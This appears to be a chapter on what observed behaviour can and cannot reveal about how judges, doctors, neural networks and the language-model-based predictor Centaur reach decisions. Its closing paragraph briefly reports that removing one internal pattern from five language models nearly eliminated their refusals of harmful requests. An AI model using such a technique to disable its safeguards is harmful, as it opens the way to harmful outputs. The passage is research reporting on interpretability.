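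### Strict judges and lenient judges

Kleinberg and colleagues tested their bail model on 110,938 New York cases held out of its training. The model put the average risk of missing court at 62.6 percent for the riskiest 1 percent of defendants, yet judges released 48.5 percent of them. Of those released, 56.3 percent missed court. That rate should have been much further below the prediction if the judges had been using information the model lacked to pick out the safer defendants.

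That doesn't yet show a mistake, because a judge who hates to jail people might release them knowing the risk. To address this, the researchers used differences in strictness between judges. Which judge hears a case in New York depends largely on who is working that day, so strict and lenient judges in the same courthouse see similar defendants. If a strict judge differs from a lenient one only in having a lower risk cutoff for jailing, the extra people the strict judge jails should be the riskiest of those the lenient judge would release.

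The most lenient fifth of judges released 82.9 percent of defendants, and the next fifth released 6.6 percentage points fewer. If the stricter group had chosen its additional detentions in order of predicted risk, all of them would have come from the riskiest 12 percent of defendants. Only about a third did, and the rest were defendants with lower predicted risk. The additional detentions reduced missed court dates by 9.9 percent, whereas detaining the same number of people in order of predicted risk would have reduced them by 20.1 percent.

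This comparison is the most secure part of the study because it only adds detentions to the lenient judges' decisions, so the researchers don't have to guess what jailed defendants would have done. It does assume that, among defendants with the same predicted risk, those released by lenient judges are no safer than those released by strict judges. This assumption would be wrong if lenient judges were especially good at identifying and jailing dangerous defendants. To check, the researchers trained a model only on defendants released by the most lenient judges. The model predicted outcomes well for defendants released by stricter judges, which it should not have done if the lenient judges had that skill.

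Their best-known figures also assume that the defendants whom judges jailed would have behaved like released defendants with similar records. If the model made every decision and released as many people as the judges did, missed court dates would fall by 24.7 percent. If it allowed as many missed court dates as before, the number of people in jail would fall by about 42 percent. But the model would release some people whom judges had jailed, and nobody knows how they would have behaved. If judges could see gang tattoos that predicted missed court dates, and never released anyone who had one, the records of released defendants would make the jailed ones look safer than they are.

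As a check, Kleinberg and colleagues tested the worst case, in which everyone jailed by the most lenient judges would have missed court. At the judges' release rate, the model still kept 58 percent of its advantage, reducing missed court appearances by about 14 percent. Most of the gain came from jailing high-risk people whom judges had released, and those people's outcomes are on record.

To find out whether judges' private information helped them, Kleinberg and colleagues trained another model to predict the judges' rulings instead of the defendants' behaviour. This "predicted judge" uses only what is in the records, so a real judge who makes good use of what they observe in the courtroom should do better. But for the same increase in detentions that had cut missed court dates by 9.9 percent under the real judges, the predicted judge would have cut them by 13.4 percent. The researchers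 concluded that whatever moved judges away from their usual pattern was noise.

This goes a little too far. The predicted judge leaves out everything that isn't in the records, such as a useful remark from the defendant or the judge's bad mood. Its success shows that the harmful influences outweighed the useful ones on average. Judges could still have had useful information that their inconsistency hid.

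Judges may worry about violence as well as missed court dates, but that doesn't explain why they did worse in the study, because the model would also have reduced new arrests for violent crime by 15 percent at the judges' own release rate. A concern about race doesn't explain it either, because the researchers could hold the racial make-up of the jail population constant and lose almost none of the benefit. They had no data on defendants' jobs or families.

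To address aims they couldn't measure, Kleinberg and colleagues turned to a 1981 experiment in Philadelphia, in which half of 16 judges received guidelines based on predicted risk. Those judges changed their decisions. Kleinberg and colleagues argue that judges who had already been pursuing their aims as well as possible would have ignored the guidelines. But a recommendation can affect a judge in ways other than by providing information. Albright's *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* studied bail judges who saw recommendations in some cases and not in others, and found that a lenient recommendation made lenient rulings 30 to 40 percent more common in marginal cases. The results fit the idea that a recommendation changes the consequences a judge faces for a decision. For example, a judge who releases someone on official advice may expect less blame if the release goes badly.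 The Philadelphia judges might then have changed their rulings without having been wrong about anyone's risk. In that case, the guidelines would work like a change in F, even though they look like an additional input.

### What it takes to prove a mistake

Rambachan (2022), in *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data*, proved that we cannot call a judge's ruling a mistake without assuming something about both aims and outcomes. If every fact about a defendant may affect how much the judge minds jailing that person, then whatever the pattern of rulings, some set of aims will justify it. And if jailed defendants might have behaved in any way at all had they been released, some private information will justify the pattern too.

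Two assumptions make the test possible. The first is that only certain recorded traits, such as age or the seriousness of the charge, affect the judge's aims, while all other facts matter only as clues to risk. The second is a limit on how risky the jailed defendants could have been, which again comes from comparing judges who see similar cases.

Suppose our judge sees 1,000 defendants with records like Adams's and releases 800, of whom 80 miss court. A more lenient judge sees another 1,000 just like them and releases 980, of whom 100 miss court. Even if all 20 defendants jailed by the lenient judge would have missed court, no more than 120 in either group would miss court if everyone were released. So of the 200 our judge jailed, at most 120 − 80 = 40, or 20 percent, would have missed court.

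The judge also releases many defendants with records like Baker's, and 30 percent of them miss court. If the judge knows defendants' risks accurately and releases only people below some cutoff, that cutoff must be at least 30 percent. If the judge jails only people above the same cutoff, the cutoff can be at most 20 percent. No cutoff meets both conditions, whatever the judge saw in the courtroom. Private information can explain the rulings on one Adams and one Baker, but not this pattern in thousands of cases. Different aims can still explain the pattern if the two groups differ in something the judge cares about. The test therefore compares only defendants who are alike in the traits that are allowed to affect the judge's aims.

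Rambachan and Ludwig (2024), in *Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data*, applied the test to the 25 judges who had heard the most cases between 2008 and 2013, each with at least 5,000. Five judges failed if their aims could depend on a defendant's race and age, eight if their aims could depend on race and whether the charge was a felony, and six if their aims depended on no trait. These counts are adjusted because some judges would fail by chance in so many tests. Without the adjustment, between 12 and 14 failed. When the researchers counted new arrests as well as missed court dates, at least 16 failed.

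The often-quoted result that at least 20 percent of New York judges make systematic mistakes refers to five of the 25 busiest judges. It is a minimum because a judge passes the test if some permitted aim and some private information could justify the rulings, so a judge who passes may still be making mistakes.

The judges who failed made all their largest errors on defendants in the lowest two or highest two of ten bands of predicted risk. Every judge passed when the researchers looked only at the middle bands. Where the data were clear enough to tell, the judges who failed treated low-risk and high-risk defendants as more alike than they were.

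Rambachan also points out that Kleinberg and colleagues' earlier study, which pooled all judges and compared them with one model, could identify mistakes only if judges shared the same aims, applied them equally to every defendant and had the same private information. Rambachan's method tests each judge separately and needs none of these assumptions. But it still requires that unrecorded facts matter to the judge only as clues to risk. Suppose Baker's children are not in the data, single parents miss court more often because they can't find childcare, and the judge knows this but releases single parents out of mercy. The test could count that mercy as a mistake about risk.

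Proof that judges make mistakes is not a reason to let a model make every decision. Rambachan estimated that a statistical rule would do at least as well as these judges if it replaced them only for defendants with very low or very high risk. If it replaced them in every case, the result could be better or worse, depending on how bad one considers it to jail someone who would have come to court. New York changed its bail rules in 2019, so the figures describe judges working under the old rules.

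### Judges who override a risk score

New York judges had only a weak checklist. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied a large mid-Atlantic city where judges saw two risk scores, from 1 to 6, and a recommendation to release or detain. The scores predicted missed court dates and new arrests, which the researchers together call misconduct. The judges also saw information the algorithm did not use, including the defendant's race, address and a detailed description of the charges, and they often overruled the recommendation.

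A judge may overrule an algorithm only because its designers chose a cutoff that seems too strict or too lenient. To control for this, the researchers compared each judge with the algorithm at the judge's own release rate. If a judge released 80 of every 100 defendants, they estimated how much misconduct would have followed from releasing the 80 with the lowest risk scores. A judge who agrees with the algorithm about who is riskier, and disagrees only about how many to release, would have the same misconduct rate as the algorithm.

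On average, the judges did worse than the algorithm by 2.4 percentage points of misconduct, or about 15 percent. Ninety percent of them did worse and 10 percent did better. Nearly 70 percent of the judges would have done better by choosing their overrides at random. Angelova and colleagues report the same 90–10 split in the journal version, published in 2025.

Some of the 80 defendants with the lowest scores were in jail, so the researchers had to estimate whether they would have committed misconduct if released. They compared misconduct among low-scoring defendants under strict and lenient judges, then extended the trend to an imaginary judge who released all of these defendants. The headline figure depends heavily on this step. Without using the random assignment of judges, one can say only that between 0 and 98 percent of judges do worse than the algorithm. The researchers got similar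 results from several ways of extending the trend, including a cautious one that went only as far as the most lenient real judge and put limits on the rest.

The researchers also have to assume that judges are trying only to prevent misconduct by defendants. That is more reasonable here than in most settings, because the law in this city allows no other aim. The results were similar when the researchers counted only missed court dates, only new arrests or only violent arrests, and when they looked separately at defendants of different races, ages and charges. If some judges pursue an aim that the law forbids, they still do worse than the algorithm at their legal task, but they may be judging the risks correctly.

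Comparing the two groups of judges helps to tell private information from error. Angelova and colleagues trained models to predict each group's rulings. The better judges did better than the model of their own rulings, so they seem to have used private information well, while the other judges did worse than the model of theirs. Both groups used the recorded facts in much the same way, but the weaker judges gave too much weight to an out-of-state address, for instance. They also jailed more low-risk defendants after hearing the case of someone else who had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release. In a survey, the better judges gave more importance to mental health, drug problems and money, and the weaker ones to demographic facts such as race.

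So New York's average may have hidden a minority of judges who knew something useful. Private information and error can also occur together, since the same judge can learn something relevant in the courtroom and be misled by something irrelevant.

### Patients who look the same on paper

A test of accuracy can miss useful information in an expert's predictions. *Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2023) gives a made-up example in which an outcome Y is the sum of a recorded value X, an unrecorded value U and some noise. A model that has only X predicts X. An expert who has both values uses them crudely, adding 1 for each positive value and subtracting 1 for each negative one. If X is 10 and U is 1, the outcome is about 11, the model predicts 10 and the expert predicts 2. The expert will usually be much less accurate than the model, but the expert's prediction contains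 information about U that no model could get from X.

We can look for hidden information in real decisions by finding pairs of cases with identical records and swapping the expert's decisions between them. If the expert has no useful private information, swapping should improve the decisions about as often as it makes them worse. If the expert has some, swapping should mostly make them worse.

The researchers tried this with 3,617 patients who came to three hospitals with bleeding in the stomach or intestines. Emergency doctors had to decide whether to admit them. The Glasgow-Blatchford score, a standard measure of risk, uses nine facts about the patient, such as blood pressure, pulse and whether the patient has fainted. Alur and colleagues counted an admission as correct if the patient needed an urgent procedure to stop the bleeding, died within 30 days, or went home but had to come back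 within 30 days.

By that standard the doctors were right 55 percent of the time. They admitted 86 percent of patients, although only about 42 percent of all patients turned out to need it. Admitting everyone with a score above 1 was right 60 percent of the time and caught 98 percent of those who needed admission, compared with the doctors' 99 percent. A cutoff of 7 was right 79 percent of the time but caught only 73 percent of them, and few doctors would accept that trade.

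The researchers then matched 1,000 pairs of patients who were identical on all nine facts. In most pairs, swapping the doctors' decisions changed nothing, usually because both patients had received the same decision. Swapping made the decisions worse in 42 pairs and better in two. If the doctors had known nothing beyond the nine facts, a result this lopsided would almost never occur. The doctors therefore knew something that the score did not contain, even though they were less accurate than a simple cutoff.

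This conclusion requires far fewer assumptions than the ones about bail. It doesn't depend on a model of what the doctors were trying to achieve, and it holds however much worse one thinks it is to send home a sick patient than to admit a healthy one. But it does require knowing the outcome for both patients in a pair. With bail, one of the two defendants would often be in jail, so a court couldn't tell whether the swap had made things better or worse.

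The method also assumes that the decision doesn't affect the outcome, a limitation Alur and colleagues acknowledge, and that assumption may be false here. A patient in a hospital bed may get an urgent procedure that nobody would have ordered for the same patient at home, and the admission would then look correct because it led to the procedure. This is less of a worry because a specialist, not the emergency doctor, usually decided on the procedure, and because the researchers counted patients who went home and had to return.

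The test doesn't identify what extra information the doctors used. It may have been whether a patient was taking blood thinners, which make bleeding worse and are not among the score's nine facts. A hospital could record that and add it to a model. If that was the only extra information the doctors used, their decisions would no longer reflect anything the model lacked.

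## How much does behaviour reveal about the processing?

Swapping the emergency doctors' decisions showed that the doctors knew something the nine facts left out, but not how they got from what they knew to a decision. The cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn called two systems weakly equivalent if they give the same outputs for the same inputs, and strongly equivalent if they also follow the same algorithm, using the same basic operations. The PSA's points system and a table of its finished scores are only weakly equivalent, because looking up a score involves no adding.

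Comparing outputs can therefore rule out strong equivalence but can't establish it. In *Process-Constituted Intelligence*, Richardson, Varlet and colleagues (2026) rename Pylyshyn's standard "hard" equivalence and think it is too demanding for comparing brains with computers. They prefer to ask whether a machine works on a problem roughly as people do, for instance by trying something, failing and revising, and they call this looser match "strong" equivalence.

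### Adding on a clock face

A meeting that starts at 10 and lasts three hours ends at 1. This is modular addition, in which the count starts again after a fixed number, here 12. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small neural networks to do this kind of addition with 59 numbers instead of 12, then tried to work out which algorithm each network had learned.

The networks usually represented the numbers as points on a circle, like the hours on a clock. What Zhong and colleagues call the clock algorithm adds the angles of these points. For example, ten o'clock (300 degrees) plus three o'clock (90 degrees) makes 390 degrees, a full turn plus 30, which is one o'clock. The pizza algorithm instead finds the point halfway between the two numbers. All pairs with the same sum have their midpoints on one straight line through the centre, so the network can read off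 the answer from the pizza slice that contains the midpoint.

The pizza algorithm has trouble with numbers on opposite sides of the circle, because their midpoint is at or near the centre, where all the slices meet.

| Hours | Correct sum | Sum of the angles | Midpoint's distance from the centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 and 7 | 1 | 390°, the same as 30° | 0.97 |
| 3 and 10 | 1 | 390°, the same as 30° | 0.26 |
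| 1 and 7 | 8 | 240° | 0 |
| 2 and 8 | 10 | 300° | 0 |

The last two pairs have different sums but the same midpoint, so the pizza algorithm can't distinguish them on this circle. The networks used several circles with the numbers in a different order on each, so that two numbers opposite each other on one circle were closer together on another. A pizza network can therefore get nearly every sum right, as a clock network can.

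Zhong and colleagues therefore looked at more than the answers. Each network gives every candidate answer c a score and picks the highest. On one circle, where w is the angle that corresponds to an increase of 1, the scores for a + b should be

clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

The last cosine is 1 in both formulas for the correct answer, so the clock's score is the same for every pair, while the pizza's falls as the two numbers approach opposite sides of the circle. One of the networks had standard attention, which can multiply one input by another, and its scores depended little on how far apart the numbers were. The researchers fixed the attention in another network so that it couldn't multiply, and its scores depended strongly on that distance. When they reduced this network to a single circle, the pizza formula explained about 99 percent of the variation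 in its scores and the clock formula about 75 percent.

So we could hardly tell the two networks apart from their final answers alone, but we could if we also recorded how strongly each one favoured its answers. What we can infer from the output depends on how much of it we record. Court records of release or detention likewise give only the final answer and leave out how close the judge came to ruling the other way.

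### One algorithm or two?

In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) deny that the clock and pizza networks use different algorithms. They compare both to the Chinese remainder theorem, a way to identify a number from its remainders. If a number below 91 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and a remainder of 10 when divided by 13, it can only be 10. According to McCracken and colleagues, the networks do something similar but less exact. The neurons that use one circle narrow the answer to a group of neighbours on that circle, and the groups from several circles overlap at the correct answer.

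An abstract algorithm is a template that leaves open how each step is carried out. Programmers also use "algorithm" in this sense. Two programs that search a network by visiting all of a point's neighbours, then all of the neighbours' neighbours, use the same algorithm even if they store the list of points differently.

In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) downloaded the networks that Zhong and colleagues had trained and studied all the neurons that shared a circle as a single object, rather than interpreting them one by one. In both the pizza network and the supposed clock network, two dimensions captured more than 99 percent of the variation in the signals reaching those neurons, and the signals formed the disc of midpoints expected from the pizza algorithm. The researchers concluded that the clock circuit is possible in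 theory but "does not occur naturally in practice".

The two original networks still score differently on Zhong and colleagues' measures, so something in their processing differs too. The dispute is about whether that difference is large enough to count as a different algorithm. By Pylyshyn's standard the basic operations matter, and the clock needs multiplication while the pizza needs only absolute values. A network that used the clock would therefore not be strongly equivalent to a pizza network, even if both fitted McCracken and colleagues' template. But if no trained network uses the clock, the example shows only that one function can have two algorithms, which we could have worked out on paper. Either way, a claim that two systems share an algorithm means little unless we know how much detail the algorithm includes.

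### Twins that no answer can separate

The clock and the pizza at least produce different scores. In *The price of knowing how a network computes*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) constructed two small networks whose outputs have identical probabilities. One is recurrent, meaning its units send signals to one another in loops. The other is a feed-forward chain, in which the signal follows a single path from input to output. The units are noisy, so the same input doesn't always lead to the same output. But two steps after the input, the output unit is equally likely to be on in both networks, whatever the starting state.

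Suppose we have one of the two networks but don't know which. After each trial, we multiply the odds by how much more probable the result was under one network than under the other. If we record only the output after two steps, that factor is always 1, so no number of trials changes the odds. If the network is the recurrent one and we also record a single unit inside it, we can expect to reach odds of 20 to 1 in about 17 trials. If we record all four units, we can expect to reach them in about four.

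He and colleagues also proved that every recurrent network has a feed-forward twin of this kind for any chosen delay. The twins match only at that delay, so someone who recorded the output at other times might be able to tell them apart. The proof shows that an experimenter can repeat one kind of test forever without learning anything about the question at hand, but it doesn't show that behaviour in general is uninformative.

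Looking inside a system doesn't always reveal its processing either. He and colleagues wanted to measure integrated information, which one theory of consciousness treats as the mark of a conscious system. When they left one unit unrecorded in one of their four-unit networks, the data were compatible with every value from 0 to 1.13 bits. That is nearly the whole possible range, since the maximum for a network of that size is 1.21 bits.

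### Formulas that predict experts

Psychologists faced the same problem with human experts long before anyone could train such networks. They found that a weighted sum of the facts in a case often predicts an expert's judgments well. Paul Hoffman warned in *The Paramorphic Representation of Clinical Judgment* (1960) that this doesn't mean the expert is calculating a weighted sum. He took the word "paramorphic" from mineralogy, where two minerals can have the same chemical composition but different crystal structures. Calcite and aragonite, for example, are both calcium carbonate, so a chemical analysis alone can't distinguish them.

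A bail judge might first check whether the defendant has missed a hearing in the past two years and, if so, order detention without reading further. If not, the judge checks for a pending charge and releases the defendant if there is none. If there is one, the judge checks for a prior conviction and detains only defendants who have one. A formula might instead give two points for a recent missed hearing, one for a pending charge and one for a prior conviction, and detain anyone with at least two points. These three yes-or-no facts have eight possible combinations, and the judge and the formula produce the same decision for all eight.

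The formula would predict every ruling perfectly and still mislead us about how the judge decides. It gives convictions a weight in every case, but this judge never looks at the convictions of defendants who recently missed a hearing. The "predicted judge" that Kleinberg and colleagues trained on court rulings could mislead us in the same way. It still works as their standard of comparison, because for that purpose it only had to reproduce the predictable part of the rulings.

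### A judge who wants nothing

Perfectly predicting rulings doesn't reveal the procedure. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved, in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, that it doesn't reveal the goal either. They suppose that an observer knows an agent's entire policy π, including what the agent would do in situations that have never arisen, so further observation would add nothing.

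They divide the agent into a reward function R, which scores each action in each situation, and a planner p, which turns a reward function into a policy. In the four-part scheme, R corresponds to the objective, and p covers everything that leads from the objective to the agent's actions, including misperception and faulty reasoning. A pair (p, R) fits the agent if p(R) = π, where π is the agent's policy.

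For any policy π and any reward function R, some planner p satisfies p(R) = π. To prove this theorem, let p be the planner that ignores its reward function and always returns π. The proof is trivial, but the theorem means that behaviour alone doesn't rule out any goal.

Armstrong and Mindermann give three pairs that fit any agent whatsoever. For a judge who jails Adams and releases Baker, they look like this.

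| Pair | What the judge wants | How the judge chooses |
|---|---|---|
| (p_π, 0) | Nothing: every ruling scores 0 | Follows a fixed list: jail Adams, release Baker |
| (p_g, R_π) | Exactly these rulings: each scores 1 and any other scores 0 | Always picks the ruling with the highest score |
| (−p_g, −R_π) | Anything but these rulings: each scores −1 and any other scores 0 | Always picks the ruling with the lowest score |

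Three judges could make the same ruling on every defendant, past or future, even if one had no aims, one was perfectly rational and one always acted against their own aims. We would dismiss all three descriptions, but we could not justify this from their rulings.

The obvious response is to prefer the simplest description. Scientists do this all the time, since infinitely many curves pass through any set of points. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity K of an object by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Anyone who has a pair that fits the judge can get the policy by applying p to R, which takes only a short instruction, so

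K(π) ≤ K(p, R) + a small constant

In the other direction, anyone who has the policy can build each of the three odd pairs from it with a few more instructions, so

K(odd pair) ≤ K(π) + a small constant

Together, these points imply that no pair that fits the judge can be much simpler than the odd ones. A preference for simplicity therefore can't rule out the odd pairs. It may even favour them, because a realistic account of the judge has to include details such as how strongly the judge weighs violence or how far a bad mood distorts the risks, and Armstrong and Mindermann argue that much of this information isn't in the rulings. They offer this last step as a conjecture, because nobody has a definition of a "realistic" account from which to prove it. The argument also requires a reasonable programming language, since in a language designed for the purpose, the correct description of the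 judge could be a single character.

Another of their results doesn't depend on the conjecture. If a goal and a way of pursuing it together fit the behaviour, then reversing both fits equally well, however realistic the original pair. A judge who wants defendants to return to court, and is fairly good at choosing rulings that bring them back, makes the same rulings as a judge who wants them to disappear and is equally bad at bringing that about. Reversing both adds almost nothing to the length of the description, so we can't use simplicity to tell a goal from its opposite.

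### What an assumption buys

In practice, people think they can tell what judges want, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that they didn't learn from observation alone. These assumptions are called normative because they concern which goals are likely and what counts as acting roughly rationally. The tests for judges' mistakes in New York also relied on assumptions about what a judge may care about.

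Suppose a judge rereads a file, notices a conviction and reverses the ruling. We would normally conclude that the original ruling was a mistake by the judge's own standards. But a judge who had no aims and only followed a fixed list of instructions would do the same if the list said "release, then reverse after rereading". The reversal is evidence of a mistake only if we assume that people's later, better-informed decisions reflect their aims. Asking judges about their values still requires assumptions, because people's answers can change with the order of the questions.

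With an assumption in place, we can learn a good deal. Inverse reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that infers goals from behaviour, often assumes that agents usually choose the better option and make more mistakes when the options are close. In one common version, the odds that a judge jails a defendant are

P(jail) / P(release) = e^(β × [R(jail) − R(release)])

where β is a positive number that says how reliably the judge follows R. If the judge jails 73 percent of one group of defendants and 88 percent of another, the exponents are about 1 and 2. So the judge's preference for jail is twice as strong in the second group. We can't tell how strong it is in absolute terms, because a judge with half the preference and twice the reliability would make the same rulings. The self-defeating judge is no longer a possibility, since we assumed that β is positive.

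In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) worked out exactly how much ambiguity about the goal remains under the most common assumptions of this kind, including perfect rationality and the formula above. They also derived conditions for how far an agent's real behaviour can depart from the assumption before the inferred goal is wrong. These conditions matter because no simple formula describes people correctly. If the second group of defendants always appears late in the day, when the judge is tired and half as reliable, the judge's preference for jailing them is four times as strong as for the first group, not twice as strong.

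Skalse and Abate expect that some ambiguity and some error in the assumptions will always remain, except perhaps in very narrow settings. But they cite work in which observing an agent in several environments reduced the ambiguity, and experiments in which a more accurate model of human behaviour reduced the error in the inferred goal. How much the remaining ambiguity and error matter depends on how the inferred goal will be used. A lawyer who only wants to predict the next ruling can use a wrong goal that happens to predict well, but a court building software to pursue the judge's aims needs the right one.

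### Centaur

The same questions arise for Centaur, a model that predicts people's behaviour better than psychologists' own theories do. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, built it by further training Llama 3.1 70B, an open language model from Meta, on written transcripts of 160 psychology experiments, with more than 60,000 participants and 10 million choices. This training added new parameters equal to 0.15 percent of the number in the original model.

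The researchers gave Centaur the earlier choices of participants who were not in its training data and had it predict each next choice. They scored its predictions with the same logarithmic penalty as the bail model, averaged over choices, so lower is better. Centaur scored 0.44, Llama 0.58 and the specialised psychological models 0.56, which correspond to probabilities of roughly 64, 56 and 57 percent for the choice the person made. Centaur beat the specialised models in every experiment but one. It also did better on a familiar task whose story had magic carpets instead of spaceships, and on one with three options instead of two.

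Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, argue that predicting someone's next choice is much easier than behaving like that person. Suppose a participant plays 100 rounds with two slot machines. One pays out 80 percent of the time and the other 20 percent, and the rates swap halfway through. If the participant switches machines only once, a model that always predicts a repeat of their previous choice will be wrong only once in the 99 rounds after the first. The model's predictions look adaptive because they are based on the participant's actual choices. When the model has to make its own choices, it keeps repeating its first one, even after the rates swap.

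When Centaur played through whole experiments and received the results of its own choices, it showed only a weak tendency to switch on the slot machines, and in some runs it never switched. Llama predicted choices less well than Centaur but switched more convincingly. A simulated learner made the choices to be predicted in this test, so this result is weaker evidence about people than the other two. In a card-sorting test outside its training, Centaur kept following old rules, and abandoned correct ones, much more often than people do.

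Binz and colleagues had also used the third task. Participants make either one or six free choices between two options, and people explore more when they have six, because they have time to use what they learn. Binz and colleagues had reported that Centaur, playing by itself, earned about as many points as people (54.1 against 52.8) and explored to a similar degree. Namazova and colleagues found that the number of remaining choices did not affect Centaur's behaviour the way it affects people's. Average scores can match even when the choices behind them come in a different order, which may explain part of the disagreement, but not why the two teams reached different conclusions about exploration.

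Other researchers continue to use Centaur as a stand-in for people. *Toward an automated science of the mind* (2026) describes Centaur's choices as often hard to distinguish from human ones, but recommends constant checks against new human data. In *Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science* (2026), AI agents designed experiments, ran each on 25 simulated participants from Centaur and developed theories from the results. The researchers then tested the theories on ten experiments with real people and found that such theories can generalise to humans. Centaur can therefore be useful for suggesting ideas even if it sometimes behaves unlike a person.

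None of this shows that Centaur thinks as people do. Pirolli (2025), in *Not Even Wrong*, calls it a step towards a unified model of "behavior sans cognition". Richardson and colleagues consider Centaur at most weakly equivalent to people, and note that it often keeps predicting choices well when researchers remove the instructions or make them misleading. A person who had never been told the rules would presumably play differently. Much of the information Centaur needs is apparently in the participant's earlier choices, which the repetition model also uses. Namazova and colleagues point out that a simulator can be useful without reproducing the mechanism, as AlphaFold predicts protein shapes without simulating how proteins fold. Their own tests matter more for Centaur as a simulator, because a model that makes different choices from people isn't even weakly equivalent to them.

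### Three routes to a surprising word

Researchers who test surprisal theory take only each word's surprisal from a language model and compare it with reading times. Some consider this an advantage because it requires no commitment about how readers represent a sentence. Buxó-Lugo, De Santo and colleagues (2026) argue in *surprisal is Not a Theory* that researchers still make such commitments implicitly by using a particular model.

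One study compared three language models of similar size, GPT-2, Pythia-160M and RoBERTa. GPT-2 and Pythia learned to predict the next word, while RoBERTa learned to fill gaps using the words on both sides. The data came from an experiment in which people completed 3,085 sentences, such as "He hated bees and feared encountering a". The final probabilities from GPT-2 and Pythia correlated at 0.92. The highest correlation between any model's probabilities and the share of people who gave each word was 0.45.

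The researchers then converted the partial results from each layer of a model into guesses about the next word, as if that layer were the last. The three models developed their guesses very differently. For a sentence about Easter Island's ecosystem, Pythia's early guesses were mostly strings of brackets, while GPT-2's included "the" and "a" from the first layer. Across 2,398 sentence openings, the share of real words among Pythia's top ten guesses started low and rose quickly, while RoBERTa's share started high, fell in the middle layers and rose again.

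Some of this difference may come from the method. GPT-2 and RoBERTa use the same table to turn words into numbers and numbers back into words, while Pythia uses two separate tables. Reading Pythia's early layers with its output table could produce nonsense even if those layers contain good information about words. Buxó-Lugo and colleagues think the separate tables explain why Pythia's early guesses contain so few words. RoBERTa also had to predict the end of an unfinished sentence, a task slightly different from its training. The experiments show convincingly that the models differ internally, but not how large the difference is.

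If surprisal theory is a computational-level theory, it can be true even though two networks arrive at similar surprisals by different routes. Marr expected a single function to have many algorithms, just as cash registers can add with gears or chips. Buxó-Lugo and colleagues think that surprisal from a language model is hard to fit into a computational-level theory, because choosing a model means choosing an algorithm that nobody understands. But surprisal theory is about readers, so it would take evidence about readers to refute it.

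The experiments are evidence against treating the models as interchangeable. A correlation of 0.92 means that GPT-2 and Pythia share about 85 percent of the variation in their probabilities. For the remaining 15 percent, the theory's predictions depend on which model a researcher picks, and choosing the right one requires an independent account of readers' expectations. Without such an account, the theory can be criticised as tautological.

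Inferring how people read from how well a model fits their reading times is unsafe. Buxó-Lugo and colleagues describe a popular set of reading times, cited by more than 120 papers, whose original release misaligned the times with the text by one word. Researchers had still found good fits between surprisal and these times, so a good fit evidently didn't show even which word the reader was processing.

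Richard Futrell, who had defended explanations that make no commitments about representation, largely accepts the limit on what we can infer about mechanisms. In *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, Futrell and Mahowald (2026) agree that researchers should say which level they want to explain and what evidence would bear on it. But they expect systems that solve the same hard problem to arrive at some of the same solutions. One of their critics had pointed out that sharks find prey by sensing electricity and dolphins by using echoes. Futrell and Mahowald reply that dolphin scientists would still learn a lot from a shark whose brain they could examine, even if they learned mainly that there was another way to find prey. On this view, researchers can use a language model to form hypotheses about people, which they then have to test on people.

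### Evidence that narrows the options

Response times can separate procedures that lead to identical decisions. The judge who stops reading after finding a recent missed hearing should rule faster on those defendants, whereas a judge who adds up points should take about as long with everyone. People tend to take longer when their choice is harder to predict. Binz and colleagues fitted a statistical model to nearly 4 million response times from their experiments, using Centaur's uncertainty about each choice. It accounted for 87 percent of the variation, compared with 77 percent for the specialised models. Centaur's probabilities therefore contain information about which choices people find hard, but Centaur produces every choice in a single pass through the same layers, so it doesn't take longer over the hard ones.

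Errors can also distinguish procedures, but a system that is nearly always right makes few of them. Zhong and colleagues produced more errors by restricting their networks to one circle at a time. The pizza network's accuracy then dropped to zero for numbers a certain distance apart, while the supposed clock network's accuracy didn't depend on the distance. The pizza network's overall accuracy was 33 percent with one circle and 91 percent with three. Psychologists similarly make people answer under time pressure or while remembering a list of digits.

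With a neural network, researchers can also compare internal recordings. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) describes six procedures for checking whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four sort the list first, and two use counting to find duplicates. Sun and Toneva built 100 networks for each procedure, all at least 96 percent accurate, and measured whether networks with the same procedure were more alike inside than networks with different ones. On a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 means that two procedures are indistinguishable from the internal recordings, pairs of different sorting procedures averaged 0.43, while pairs of one sorting and one counting procedure averaged 0.01. Researchers can therefore use the measure to tell whether two procedures are related, as well as whether they are the same, which is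 useful when they disagree about how much detail an algorithm includes. But Sun and Toneva knew which procedure each network used because they had built the networks, and nobody has that information about a brain.

Researchers also intervene on a system's signals, because recording a signal doesn't show that the system uses it. In one study, He and colleagues gave language models sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to", for which the answer is "Mary". They then replaced the signals of a few attention heads, small components that pass information between words, with those from a sentence with a different answer. If the model switched to the other answer, those heads carried the information that determined it. Ten copies of Pythia-160M, whose training differed only in its random starting point, had accuracies between 91 and 99 percent, but they differed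 in how many heads it took to switch the answer. Two copies needed one head, four needed two, and three needed three. In the remaining copy, the smallest set they found had five.

Interventions also need enough trials. When He and colleagues judged sets of heads from only 100 pairs of sentences, they accepted 38 percent of claims that were false by half a percentage point. With a stricter procedure that fixes the required amount of evidence in advance, they accepted none of these claims in 3,600 tests. They used the same procedure to study why models refuse harmful requests. In five models, removing a single pattern from the internal signals cut refusal rates from 65–91 percent to at most 1.4 percent. Nobody could have inferred from the original refusal rates that refusal depended so heavily on one pattern.

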